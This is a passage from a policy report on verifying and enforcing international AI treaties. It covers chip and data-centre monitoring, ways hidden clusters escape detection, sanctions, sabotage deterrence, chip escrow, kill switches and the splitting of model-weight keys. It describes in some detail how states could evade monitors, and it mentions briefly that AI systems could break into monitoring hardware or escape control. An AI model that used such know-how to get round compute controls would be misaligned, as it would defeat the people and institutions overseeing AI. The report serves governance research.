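| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but they have unsolved security problems and some chips may need replacing |
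| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared use | Some versions fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts check whether the declared work accounts for them | Sensors fit existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready; success depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are |
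| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar; success depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the results |

The three layers that rely on people are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues think states could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers have done substantially more work on them. They also limit their study to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a smaller project could escape most of the system.

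Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement states could verify today and which would take five years of serious effort. They rate agreements to pool resources for a common goal highest. States can already verify these, because the members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses what they contribute. This counts in favour of a joint AGI project. States can also verify agreements to share knowledge or chips, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the five years. Harack and colleagues rate a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies as a "maybe".

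Agreements on AI-enabled weapons are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as very limited today and still limited after five years, since few armed forces would let a rival examine the software in their drones. The most prominent AI commitment between the US and China, the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen, comes close to this category and is therefore one of the hardest to check.

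The forecast for data centres is more encouraging because it rests on pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. They still think verification can succeed. But five years is a long time if an intelligence explosion could start sooner, and the five years only begin once governments make a serious effort.

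### Finding hidden data centres

None of the taps or sensors helps with a data centre that the verifier does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which corresponds to AI chips with the combined performance of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s. Smaller facilities are much harder to detect.

Smaller data centres are harder to spot, mostly because their cooling equipment is less conspicuous. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a fairly small building but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look odd on a building that size. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside. Small sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records.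 The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but millions of businesses use as much power as the container.

The figure of 10,000 deserves some caution because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single open-source analysis, in which a program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, but there were only four of those, and intelligence agencies may well have better methods.

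A government that hides a data centre on purpose can avoid detection more easily than these numbers suggest. It might put the chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

Sales records are another way to look for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is high enough to be a concern. Investigators may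 also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would need to reach the caps in the treaty proposals. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the table assumes that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that.

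| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Current detection methods suit a loose cap much better than a strict one. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a cheating party would need a site with around 100,000 H100-equivalents to exceed the cap within a year, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably miss the site.

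### Why every threshold erodes

A loose cap becomes less safe over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. A dangerous capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁶ in about two years and 10²⁵ in a little over four. By then, 10,000 hidden chips could produce it in a month. Better chips also pack the same compute into smaller buildings, and new training methods make it easier to spread a training run over several sites.

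The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make more clusters worth hiding and more actors able to cheat. Each reduction would presumably also need every party's consent, including that of any party that may have grown much stronger since it agreed to the original cap.

Controlling chip production makes cheating much easier to detect. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow after the treaty starts, and inspectors only have to search for chips made before then. Those chips will eventually wear out, but until they do, better algorithms will make each one more useful, so a cluster that was harmless when the treaty began may become dangerous.

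### How far can research be monitored?

One response is to restrict research that improves algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who works at MIRI, asks how governments could check that nobody is doing this research, but leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

Small experiments are nearly impossible to detect. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world.

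Some features of AI research make it easier to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a lot of compute. If all the big clusters are monitored, inspectors can review the code of each training run there and look for unpublished methods. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited, and Scher suggests tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate. A legal ban would deter many of them. Scher guesses that total effort might fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

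Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for detecting cheating, some for finding covert projects and others for checking known organisations, monitored chips or the spread of dangerous know-how. Known AI companies could have automated reviews of their code, or resident auditors like those the US nuclear regulator has stationed at power plants since 1978. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find covert projects. Governments could pay for tips, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

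Inspectors could also be allowed to search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand an inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. If states hesitate to use it against their equals, it may be of little use against a superpower.

Cheating becomes harder to detect once AI systems do most of the research. A secret project would then need compute and a capable model but hardly any people, leaving few potential whistleblowers or staff to interview. The layers of verification that are ready today would weaken just as AI started to shift the balance of power. But automation would help inspectors in one way, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of scientists, which governments could easily abuse for political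 repression. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and remains uncertain how easy verification would be.

### Verification after a power shift

Cankaya's design deters a state that wants to keep its cheating secret as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is larger than the expected gain, so it does not have to make cheating impossible. If a state would gain 3 units from a violation and lose 10 if caught, even a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. If the state then became so strong that it would lose only 2, certain detection would no longer deter it, and it would have no particular reason to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten, like Baker and colleagues, treat the response to a violation as a separate problem, so none of these systems by itself compels a state to comply.

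A stronger state can also end the checks. The taps, the sensors and the isolated room are all on its territory, and the inspectors need its permission to enter. Even North Korea, poor and isolated, expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002. The leading state might prefer to stay in the treaty and obstruct the inspectors with delays and technical disputes, which the other parties would find harder to answer than an expulsion.

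The stronger side would probably also be better at cheating secretly. It could practise attacks on a copy of the monitoring equipment, which Cankaya points out is a danger even between equals. Its AI systems might break into the hardware that the weaker side trusts. It might eventually build a secret chip factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider infeasible today but expect to get easier as smaller amounts of compute begin to matter.

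Monitoring has to be in place before the shift in power. Installation takes time, and the inspectors' first count of chips is most useful when few have had a chance to disappear. Monitoring is also easier to agree on while the parties are roughly equal, because each wants to inspect the others and has to accept inspection in return. A state that no longer fears its rivals has little to gain from inspecting them, so it has little reason to accept their inspectors.

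Working monitors also make an agreed slowdown in AI development more useful. A slowdown can weaken a declining state's motive to attack, but only if that state can see that the other parties are complying.

After a large shift in power, the main benefit left from verification is warning time. To break the agreement openly, a state has to expel the inspectors or disable the taps, and everyone will know. Nearly four years passed between North Korea's expulsion of inspectors and its first nuclear test. With AI, the interval could be far shorter. A state with a million H100-equivalents in monitored data centres could remove the monitors and complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. It might need even less time. The gateway only keeps results from leaving, so unless the verifier also accounted for how the chips were used, a host could try to train the forbidden model in secret and collect it on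 the day it cut the cables.

The warning would be longer if the treaty limited how many chips a state may keep running, and longer still if chips stopped working without regular permission from the other parties. This guarantee has to be in place before the shift in power. The value of a month of warning depends on whether the other states can still act on it. Warnings can also be dangerous, because a rival that mistakes a broken sensor for the start of a breakout might launch a preventive attack on a state that was complying with the treaty.

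## What could the other parties do to a violator?

When a state breaks an AI agreement, the other parties can withdraw the benefits it received under the agreement, restrict its trade, cut off its supply of chips, sabotage its AI project or attack it. Most of these responses become less effective as the violator grows stronger. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who can apply it | How fast it works | What survives a large power shift |
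|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of treaty benefits | Any party that supplies them | Days to months | Little, unless the violator still needs the benefits |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Large trading partners and issuers of major currencies | Months to years | Little, if the violator has become richer and more self-sufficient |
| Denial of chips and chipmaking equipment | The few states that host the suppliers | Years, if the violator has a large stock | Almost nothing once it has enough chips or its own plants |
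| Sabotage | States with strong cyber forces or agents inside the project | Hours to months, after long preparation | Uncertain, since AI may also improve the violator's defences |
| Military force | A few armed forces, above all those of nuclear powers | Hours | The most, as long as the violator still fears nuclear retaliation |

A party can withdraw treaty benefits from a violator without anyone else's approval. For example, a country that rents out computing power could cut off a foreign customer within a day. This would hurt a state that depends on others for its AI, but the leading state would lose little because it would mostly supply such benefits.

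### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. It covers 204 episodes since the First World War. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning states got what they wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

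By that measure, 70 episodes succeeded, or 34 per cent. The rate was 51 per cent when the demand was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30 per cent when the aim was to weaken the target's military or force another major policy change.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. In 1997 he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Elliott replied that she and her co-authors had never claimed that sanctions worked alone, and that sanctions often accompany force.

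Counts like these can also miss threats that succeeded before anyone imposed a sanction. In the mid-1970s the US threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian nuclear programme, and South Korea then gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea depended on American troops for its defence, which made the threat hard to ignore.

Enforcing an AI agreement through sanctions would be much harder, so a success rate of 30 per cent is probably too optimistic. In most of the episodes, the sanctioning side had a far larger economy than the target, but the target under an AI agreement might be the richest state in the world. It would also have to give up something it might value more than all its foreign trade.

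Even a complete embargo might not hurt a violator enough. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare estimated in 2018 that the US would lose between 2 and 8 per cent of its GDP if it stopped trading with the rest of the world. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year would make up an 8 per cent loss in a little under three years, while one growing by 30 per cent a year would need about four months. The first months of an embargo would probably do more damage than the estimate implies, because firms need time to replace foreign parts, but capable AI might help them do so sooner.

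Sanctions failed to stop even a state as weak as North Korea from developing nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the Security Council the next month. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until October 2006, five days after the first nuclear test. By the end of 2017 the Council's sanctions covered most of North Korea's exports, but the country had carried out six nuclear tests and kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia, which was reportedly getting North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

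The Council might have achieved more in 2003, before North Korea had tested a bomb. It waited until the violation was complete, and by then North Korea could use the bomb to deter its opponents.

### The chip supply as leverage

The few firms that make the best chips could stop supplying a violator, which would be a narrower measure than restricting trade as a whole. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), most AI chips use a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run.

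| Step | Main suppliers | States with leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (printing the circuits) | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | The Netherlands, Germany, and the US, where ASML builds its light sources |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, well ahead of Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, the US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, the US |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | TSMC, with smaller roles for ASE and Amkor | Taiwan, the US |

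This leverage is strong against a state with few chips. Even with full access to foreign equipment, TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona plant, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024. A country without that access would presumably need longer. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud access could therefore hold back superintelligence without every country joining.

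The leading state is much harder to constrain with an embargo because it will already have a large stock of chips. Suppose it has a million H100-equivalents when the embargo starts, and a tenth of them fail each year. If its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the remaining chips will provide 2.7 times as much effective compute as the original million did after one year, and about 7 times as much after two.

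The embargo would still put the state at a disadvantage if its rivals kept adding chips, but only after a year or more. A state that already leads may not need that long, since it could complete a very large training run within a month using a stock of this size.

An embargo on maintenance would work faster than one on new chipmaking machines, because chip plants need a steady supply of spare parts and visits from the machine manufacturers' engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Measures like these could stop a violator from making more chips, but they would not switch off the chips already in its data centres.

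The other parties' options also depend heavily on who the violator is. If it were the US, countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have to act against an ally that helps defend them. The US is also bringing more of the chip supply chain home. In October 2025 TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, although the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

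Forethought suggests that middle powers could try to secure access to American AI by threatening to sell their chips and equipment to China instead of the US. It admits this is far outside current political debate.

China has already had years to adapt to restrictions. The US introduced broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and the Netherlands has not let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. According to *The Window Before the Workarounds* in China Focus, the controls strengthened Chinese officials' belief that they should not rely on any other power in sectors critical to national security. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. If states use chip restrictions in ordinary trade disputes, they may have little leverage left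 when they need to enforce a treaty.

### How MIRI's draft agreement would handle a breach

Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft of an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The US and China would lead the coalition and make up its initial Executive Council.

The main pressure on states outside the agreement is that members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states, although Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could ban this too. Even members would need the council's approval to sell each other chipmaking equipment, because a state could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and leave.

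If one member accuses another of cheating, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order an inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", the draft's term for measures that include cyberattacks, seizing chips and air strikes on data centres.

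The council acts only by consensus, so the US and China can each block an inspection or a penalty against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a variant from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a 15-member council that orders inspections by majority vote. Its members include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The inspected state must still approve the inspectors, however, and a superpower would have less reason to join a body that could outvote it.

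The consensus draft has looser rules on force. Any member with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may take protective actions without asking the council first. Unless the matter is urgent, the member should try sanctions and diplomacy beforehand. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

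As a result, China could veto an inspection on its own territory but not an American air strike there, and the United States could not veto a Chinese strike either. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that open rules about force strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. MIRI also hopes that the inspections and dispute procedure will give frightened governments an alternative to attacking. But neither superpower seems likely to keep its promise not to retaliate after a strike destroys its data centres.

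Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as an example of how hard it is to make withdrawal unattractive. Under their draft agreement, a state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the other parties could still take protective actions against it. But a state that wants to leave in order to use its chips has no reason to give them up first, so the draft still relies on the threat of force against the strongest member.

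### Could middle powers apply pressure without the superpowers?

If neither superpower is willing to enforce an agreement, other countries could try. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have designed a binding agreement for middle powers, which have substantial economies but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. It would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population, so they would not have to antagonise a superpower before then. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

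Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, all members would jointly impose penalties fixed in advance, starting with targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

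The plan relies on each new member giving the countries still outside more reason to join, because they would lose more by staying out of a larger bloc. Eventually, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and leaving it almost alone outside.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with describing honestly what such pressure would require, including a threat to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. But he sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. The US could also use threats or better trade terms to get members to leave one by one. The plan's supporters concede that their first version does not solve this problem and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect.

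Conjecture and ControlAI think diplomacy and trade pressure could be enough only if the bloc forms early. A superpower that believes superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that cannot punish a violation severely enough to deter it may threaten to make it fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that builds superintelligence may lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. Either outcome endangers its rivals, so they have a motive to stop the project. They could start with covert sabotage, such as persuading an insider to corrupt a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*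 that they could also strike the energy infrastructure that supplies the data centres. A state that expects this response may decide not to start the project.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the violator's project succeeds. Once a model is finished, its owner can copy the weights to other sites, so destroying one data centre achieves little.

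Rivals would therefore need to agree on when a project has gone too far, and AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear test. Hendrycks and colleagues think the greatest danger is a closed loop in which AI systems do AI research without people. But companies automate research task by task, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether the loop had closed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the proposal, calls for clear escalation protocols, which would help only if governments agreed on them beforehand.

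Rivals might also fail to find the project. The newsletter proposes greater transparency about AI infrastructure, but a state that intends to cheat can hide some of its chips, and inspectors cannot yet rule out fairly large secret sites. Sabotage also has to be very reliable to deter a state that stands to gain a lot. If success would be worth 20 times what the project costs, and the only penalty for failure is losing the project, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter a state that cares only about the average result.

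Escalation is perhaps the most serious worry. Building data centres away from cities, as the newsletter also recommends, would reduce deaths in a strike but would not remove the risk that the victim strikes back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of ballistic missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A leading state could well use its own AI to secure its networks against cyberattacks.

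Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing how states are likely to behave, not advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, likewise argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, refusing to plan for sabotage would not prevent it. This is a good reason to set rules for such a confrontation, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone.

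States have attacked dangerous technology before, but the targets were weaker than a leading AI state would be. In June 2025 Israel and then the US bombed the nuclear facilities of Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to respond with. *The Closing Window* (2026) raises the possibility that leaders would be unwilling to commit to military force to uphold limits on AI, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be worried enough to act against others. That seems plausible if they fear that any superintelligence would escape control. It is less convincing if they accepted the limits mainly to avoid falling behind, because war with a nuclear power could be worse for them than being second in AI.

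Being much richer than its rivals does not protect a state from nuclear retaliation. If AI allowed the leading state to defend itself against nuclear retaliation as well, the other parties would have no severe response left.

### Penalties that need no fresh vote

Threats of punishment deter best before the shift in power, while the future leader still needs foreign chips and markets and can't be sure it will win. The punishment also has to take effect early in a violation. If the violator or an ally can veto it, they may delay it until it no longer matters, as happened with North Korea.

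In 2015 the Security Council set up a way to reimpose sanctions on Iran that no veto could block. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any other participant in the deal could report a serious breach to the Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Since a veto could only block that resolution, Iran's friends on the Council could not use one to stop the sanctions returning.

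Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, and so did a later proposal from Russia and China for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the procedure was due to expire.

The procedure worked, but it had not kept Iran within the limits, which Iran had openly exceeded since 2019. The European governments waited six years to respond. Russia and China also declared the return of sanctions invalid, and a legal duty to impose sanctions achieves little if governments refuse to comply.

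The procedure was also useless against the strongest party. The US left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran could respond only by reducing its compliance. An automatic penalty for an AI agreement would have to apply to the US and China as well, and they may not accept one. The American plan for atomic energy that Bernard Baruch presented in 1946 would have ruled out vetoes on punishing violators, and the Soviet Union rejected it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that proposals to put advanced AI under international control face some of the same obstacles.

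If they did accept it, the same reversal of the vote could apply to deliveries of chips, spare parts and chipmaking equipment, which would stop automatically unless the other parties voted to continue them. The trigger should be an event that everyone can observe, such as inspectors losing access to a site for more than two days, so that nobody has to prove a secret training run first. A 30-day wait like the one for Iran would be too long, because a large cluster could complete a dangerous training run in that time.

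Fast, automatic penalties will sometimes be imposed on a state because of a broken sensor, so they should be easy to reverse. A two-week pause in deliveries, for example, does little lasting harm. An attack on a data centre needs a deliberate decision by people who have seen the evidence.

Even so, automatic sanctions work only if governments and companies are still willing to stop the shipments and the violator still needs them. Forethought considers a case where middle powers trade chips for access to American AI, and the US changes its mind once it has superintelligence. By then, the US might be able to dominate without its allies' support, and a refusal to send more chips would come too late.

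## What guarantees could be put in place before the shift?

While the leading state still needs the others, they can ask it to back its promise with guarantees. It could hand over something valuable that it would lose by breaking the agreement, or accept technical controls on its AI that it cannot remove alone.

Some guarantees penalize the leading state if it breaks its word, for example by taking a deposit or the use of some of its chips. Others, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, remove the option of a breach altogether. A penalty has to outweigh whatever the leading state could gain from a breach, and AI may make that gain enormous. As long as a foreclosure guarantee holds, it works regardless of the size of the gain or who is in office. In practice the distinction is blurred, because a very strong state can probably defeat most foreclosure guarantees eventually, though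 one that takes two years to defeat still gives the other parties that time to respond.

### Assets held by a third party

When someone buys a house, a neutral agent often holds the money until the seller hands over the property. This is called escrow, and states have used it too. In January 1981 the US moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money.

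Under an AI agreement, the leading state could deposit assets with a third country and forfeit them if it attacked another party. The deposit would be a reducible cost, because the state would get it back if it kept its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties: when to return the assets, how much to deposit, and how to stop the leading state from taking the deposit back by force.

Unlike the hostage deal, which was over within days, a promise of restraint has no natural end. If the assets are returned on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack the next day. The parties could instead agree to return them only a long time after the US has reached a certain level of AI. That would protect the other parties for a limited period, which they could use to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

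The size of the deposit is hard to set because one large enough to deter an aggressive government may be too large for any government to accept. In the earlier worked example, the deposit would have to exceed about 2.9 years' worth of everything the two states were dividing. To keep it a deterrent as the economy grows, Patell and Guest suggest raising it over time or choosing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. However much Americans would miss the original Declaration of Independence, though, an aggressive president might accept its loss in return for unrivalled power.

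The holder could make seizure harder by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on another party. The leading state would then have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time.

### Keeping the leading state's chips abroad

Patell and Guest's most promising solution to the problem of returning the assets is to choose an asset that the US can use while another party holds it. The US could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. The chips would never have to be returned, and the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke the agreement.

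Harack and colleagues see the same advantage in large data centres on neutral territory, since a state that left the agreement could not take all its compute with it. States could move their chips there gradually and in step. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the hardware on its own authority. Harack and colleagues suggest this to protect secrets, but it would also let a weaker party carry out the penalty if the host hesitated.

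The share of chips abroad would have to be very large to matter. Suppose the host destroys half of the leading state's chips, and better algorithms triple what the remaining chips can do each year, as they have in the past. The surviving half would match what the full stock could do before in less than eight months, even if the state made no new chips. The host would have to destroy eight-ninths of the stock to set the state back by two years.

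A planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi gives some idea of how a government might react to an escrow arrangement. In 2025 the US and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for the 5-gigawatt site, much of it for American companies. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it would hold about 5 million. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that Washington may fear a single national project taking over all the chips there, especially if the Emirati firm G42 owned them and American companies only rented their portion. An escrow arrangement would create this risk on purpose, because chips serve as a guarantee only if the state that puts them up could lose them.

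Choosing a host is difficult. A country that relies on American protection might not dare to destroy American chips, least of all after a power shift. A country hostile enough to destroy them might also do so without a breach, or threaten to in an unrelated dispute. Spreading the chips over several hosts would reduce each host's power to blackmail the chips' owner. It would also give the leading state more governments to pressure, though that state would have to win over most of them to keep its chips.

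### Kill switches and operating licences

The parties could also leave many of the chips in the leading state and give other states the means to turn them off. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes this in a plan for a joint AGI project with nine founding members. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. The aim is to stop the US from taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI.

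A shutdown command is easy to defeat if the data centre is on the leading state's territory, because that state's engineers can cut the cable that carries the command or bypass the power switch. It is safer to use chips that run only while their operating licence is regularly renewed. If someone cuts the cable, the chips stop when the current licence expires.

How long that takes depends on the licence's length. A monthly licence might last just long enough for the 29-day training run on a million chips described earlier, while a weekly one would leave time for about a quarter of it. But with very short licences, a failed connection could shut down services that hospitals or banks rely on.

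Who issues the licences also matters. Harack and colleagues point out that a state that licenses its own chips can leave the agreement with all its hardware working. If a rival issues the licences, the state could lose the use of its chips by leaving, but the rival gains power over the state's computing. Several states could issue licences jointly, but if all of them had to approve, each would have a veto, and an attacker could block any further licences by destroying one of the sites where the states keep their keys.

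The opposite rule, under which any one founder could shut down the chips, would make wrongful shutdowns likely. If each of the nine founders had a 1 per cent chance per year of using the switch through error or malice, the chance of at least one such shutdown in ten years would be about 60 per cent. Deliberate abuse is a particular worry because a founder could threaten a shutdown to demand money or concessions unrelated to AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that systems able to make binding commitments can also enable extortion.

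The leading state's best way to defeat a licence is to remove the lock. Harack and colleagues think simple locks on racks of chips might be easy to refit, but locks built into the chips could be extremely difficult to get around.

### Splitting the key to a model

Turning off chips does not help much if the leading state has copied the model weights to other chips. Forethought therefore proposes that the project encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine) agree.

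Cryptographers usually do this with a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a very large number, and then splits the key. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through any single point. Similarly, it takes six points to determine a curve whose highest term is *x*⁵.

As a small example, suppose the key is 7 and all numbers run from 0 to 10, as on a clock with 11 hours. A computer picks five random coefficients and builds the curve

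$$f(x) = 7 + 6x + 3x^2 + x^3 + 9x^4 + 4x^5 \pmod{11}$$

The key is the value of the curve at *x* = 0. The first founder gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 30, or 8 on the clock. The nine founders' shares are 8, 3, 9, 9, 3, 4, 1, 10 and 4. Any six of them can reconstruct the curve and read off the key. For the first six founders, with shares *s*₁ to *s*₆, the calculation is

$$6s_1 - 15s_2 + 20s_3 - 15s_4 + 6s_5 - s_6 = 48 - 45 + 180 - 135 + 18 - 4 = 62$$

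and 62 is 7 on the clock. If the sixth founder refuses, the other five know only that the key is 66 minus the missing share. That share could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different key, so five shares reveal nothing at all. A real key would have nearly 80 digits, too many for anyone to guess.

Under this rule, the US would need five of the other eight founders to unlock the model, and any four founders could block it. The founders could lose three shares without harm, but if they lost four, nobody could ever recover the key. All the founders would also have to trust the computer that creates the shares, since it briefly holds the whole key.

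The mathematics would still hold after a power shift, but the founders might give in to American pressure. If each of the other eight had a 20 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the rest, the US would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting the five it needs. If AI made the US so powerful that each had an 80 per cent chance of giving in, the US's chance would rise to 94 per cent. In Forethought's plan the other eight are all close partners of the US, so they may well give in together.

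The leading state could also wait until the founders unlock the model for ordinary use. Chips cannot normally run an encrypted model, so the weights have to be readable in their memory at some point, and half of the project's chips would be in the US. Confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner during processing, offers some protection, but Harack and colleagues warn that a state with physical access to the hardware might defeat it. Once someone has made a readable copy, the shares no longer protect the model.

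Even if nobody copies the weights, the leading state could train a similar model elsewhere. It would have many of the engineers who built the original and would know which methods worked. Splitting the key would then delay the state only for as long as the new training run takes, which could be weeks if it kept enough working chips.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger lock, called a flexHEG. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could block a training run above an agreed size, or stop the chip from working if the owner failed to install a regular update, for example every three months.

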